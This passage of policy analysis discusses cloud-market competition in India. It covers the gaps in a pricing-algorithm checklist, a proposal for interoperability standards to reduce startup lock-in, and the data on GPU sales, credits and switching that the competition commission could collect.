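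The checklist is useful for a retailer whose software sets prices. It covers whether an algorithm uses competitors' prices, favours the company's own products or could set prices below cost, but not cloud contracts, free credits or the cost of leaving a supplier. A cloud company could therefore pass every item while its customers remained locked in.

A narrower rule might suit the evidence better than either the checklist or the full bill. The government could require large cloud companies to support standard software connections, so that a customer could move a database or login system without rewriting it. That would help startups whether or not anyone proves that the market is too concentrated. It would also help them more than banning charges for moving data, because engineers' time is most of the cost of switching. But standards take time to write and can go out of date quickly.

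According to Nayyar, the commission has announced that it will build an evidence base for the proposed law. It could start by collecting each company's sales of GPU time in India, the terms on which startups get credits and discounts, and the number of customers who changed provider in the past year. Neither its own study nor The Dialogue's survey has published this information. It should also interview small cloud companies and the founders of startups that closed, since they are the most likely to have experienced exclusion.
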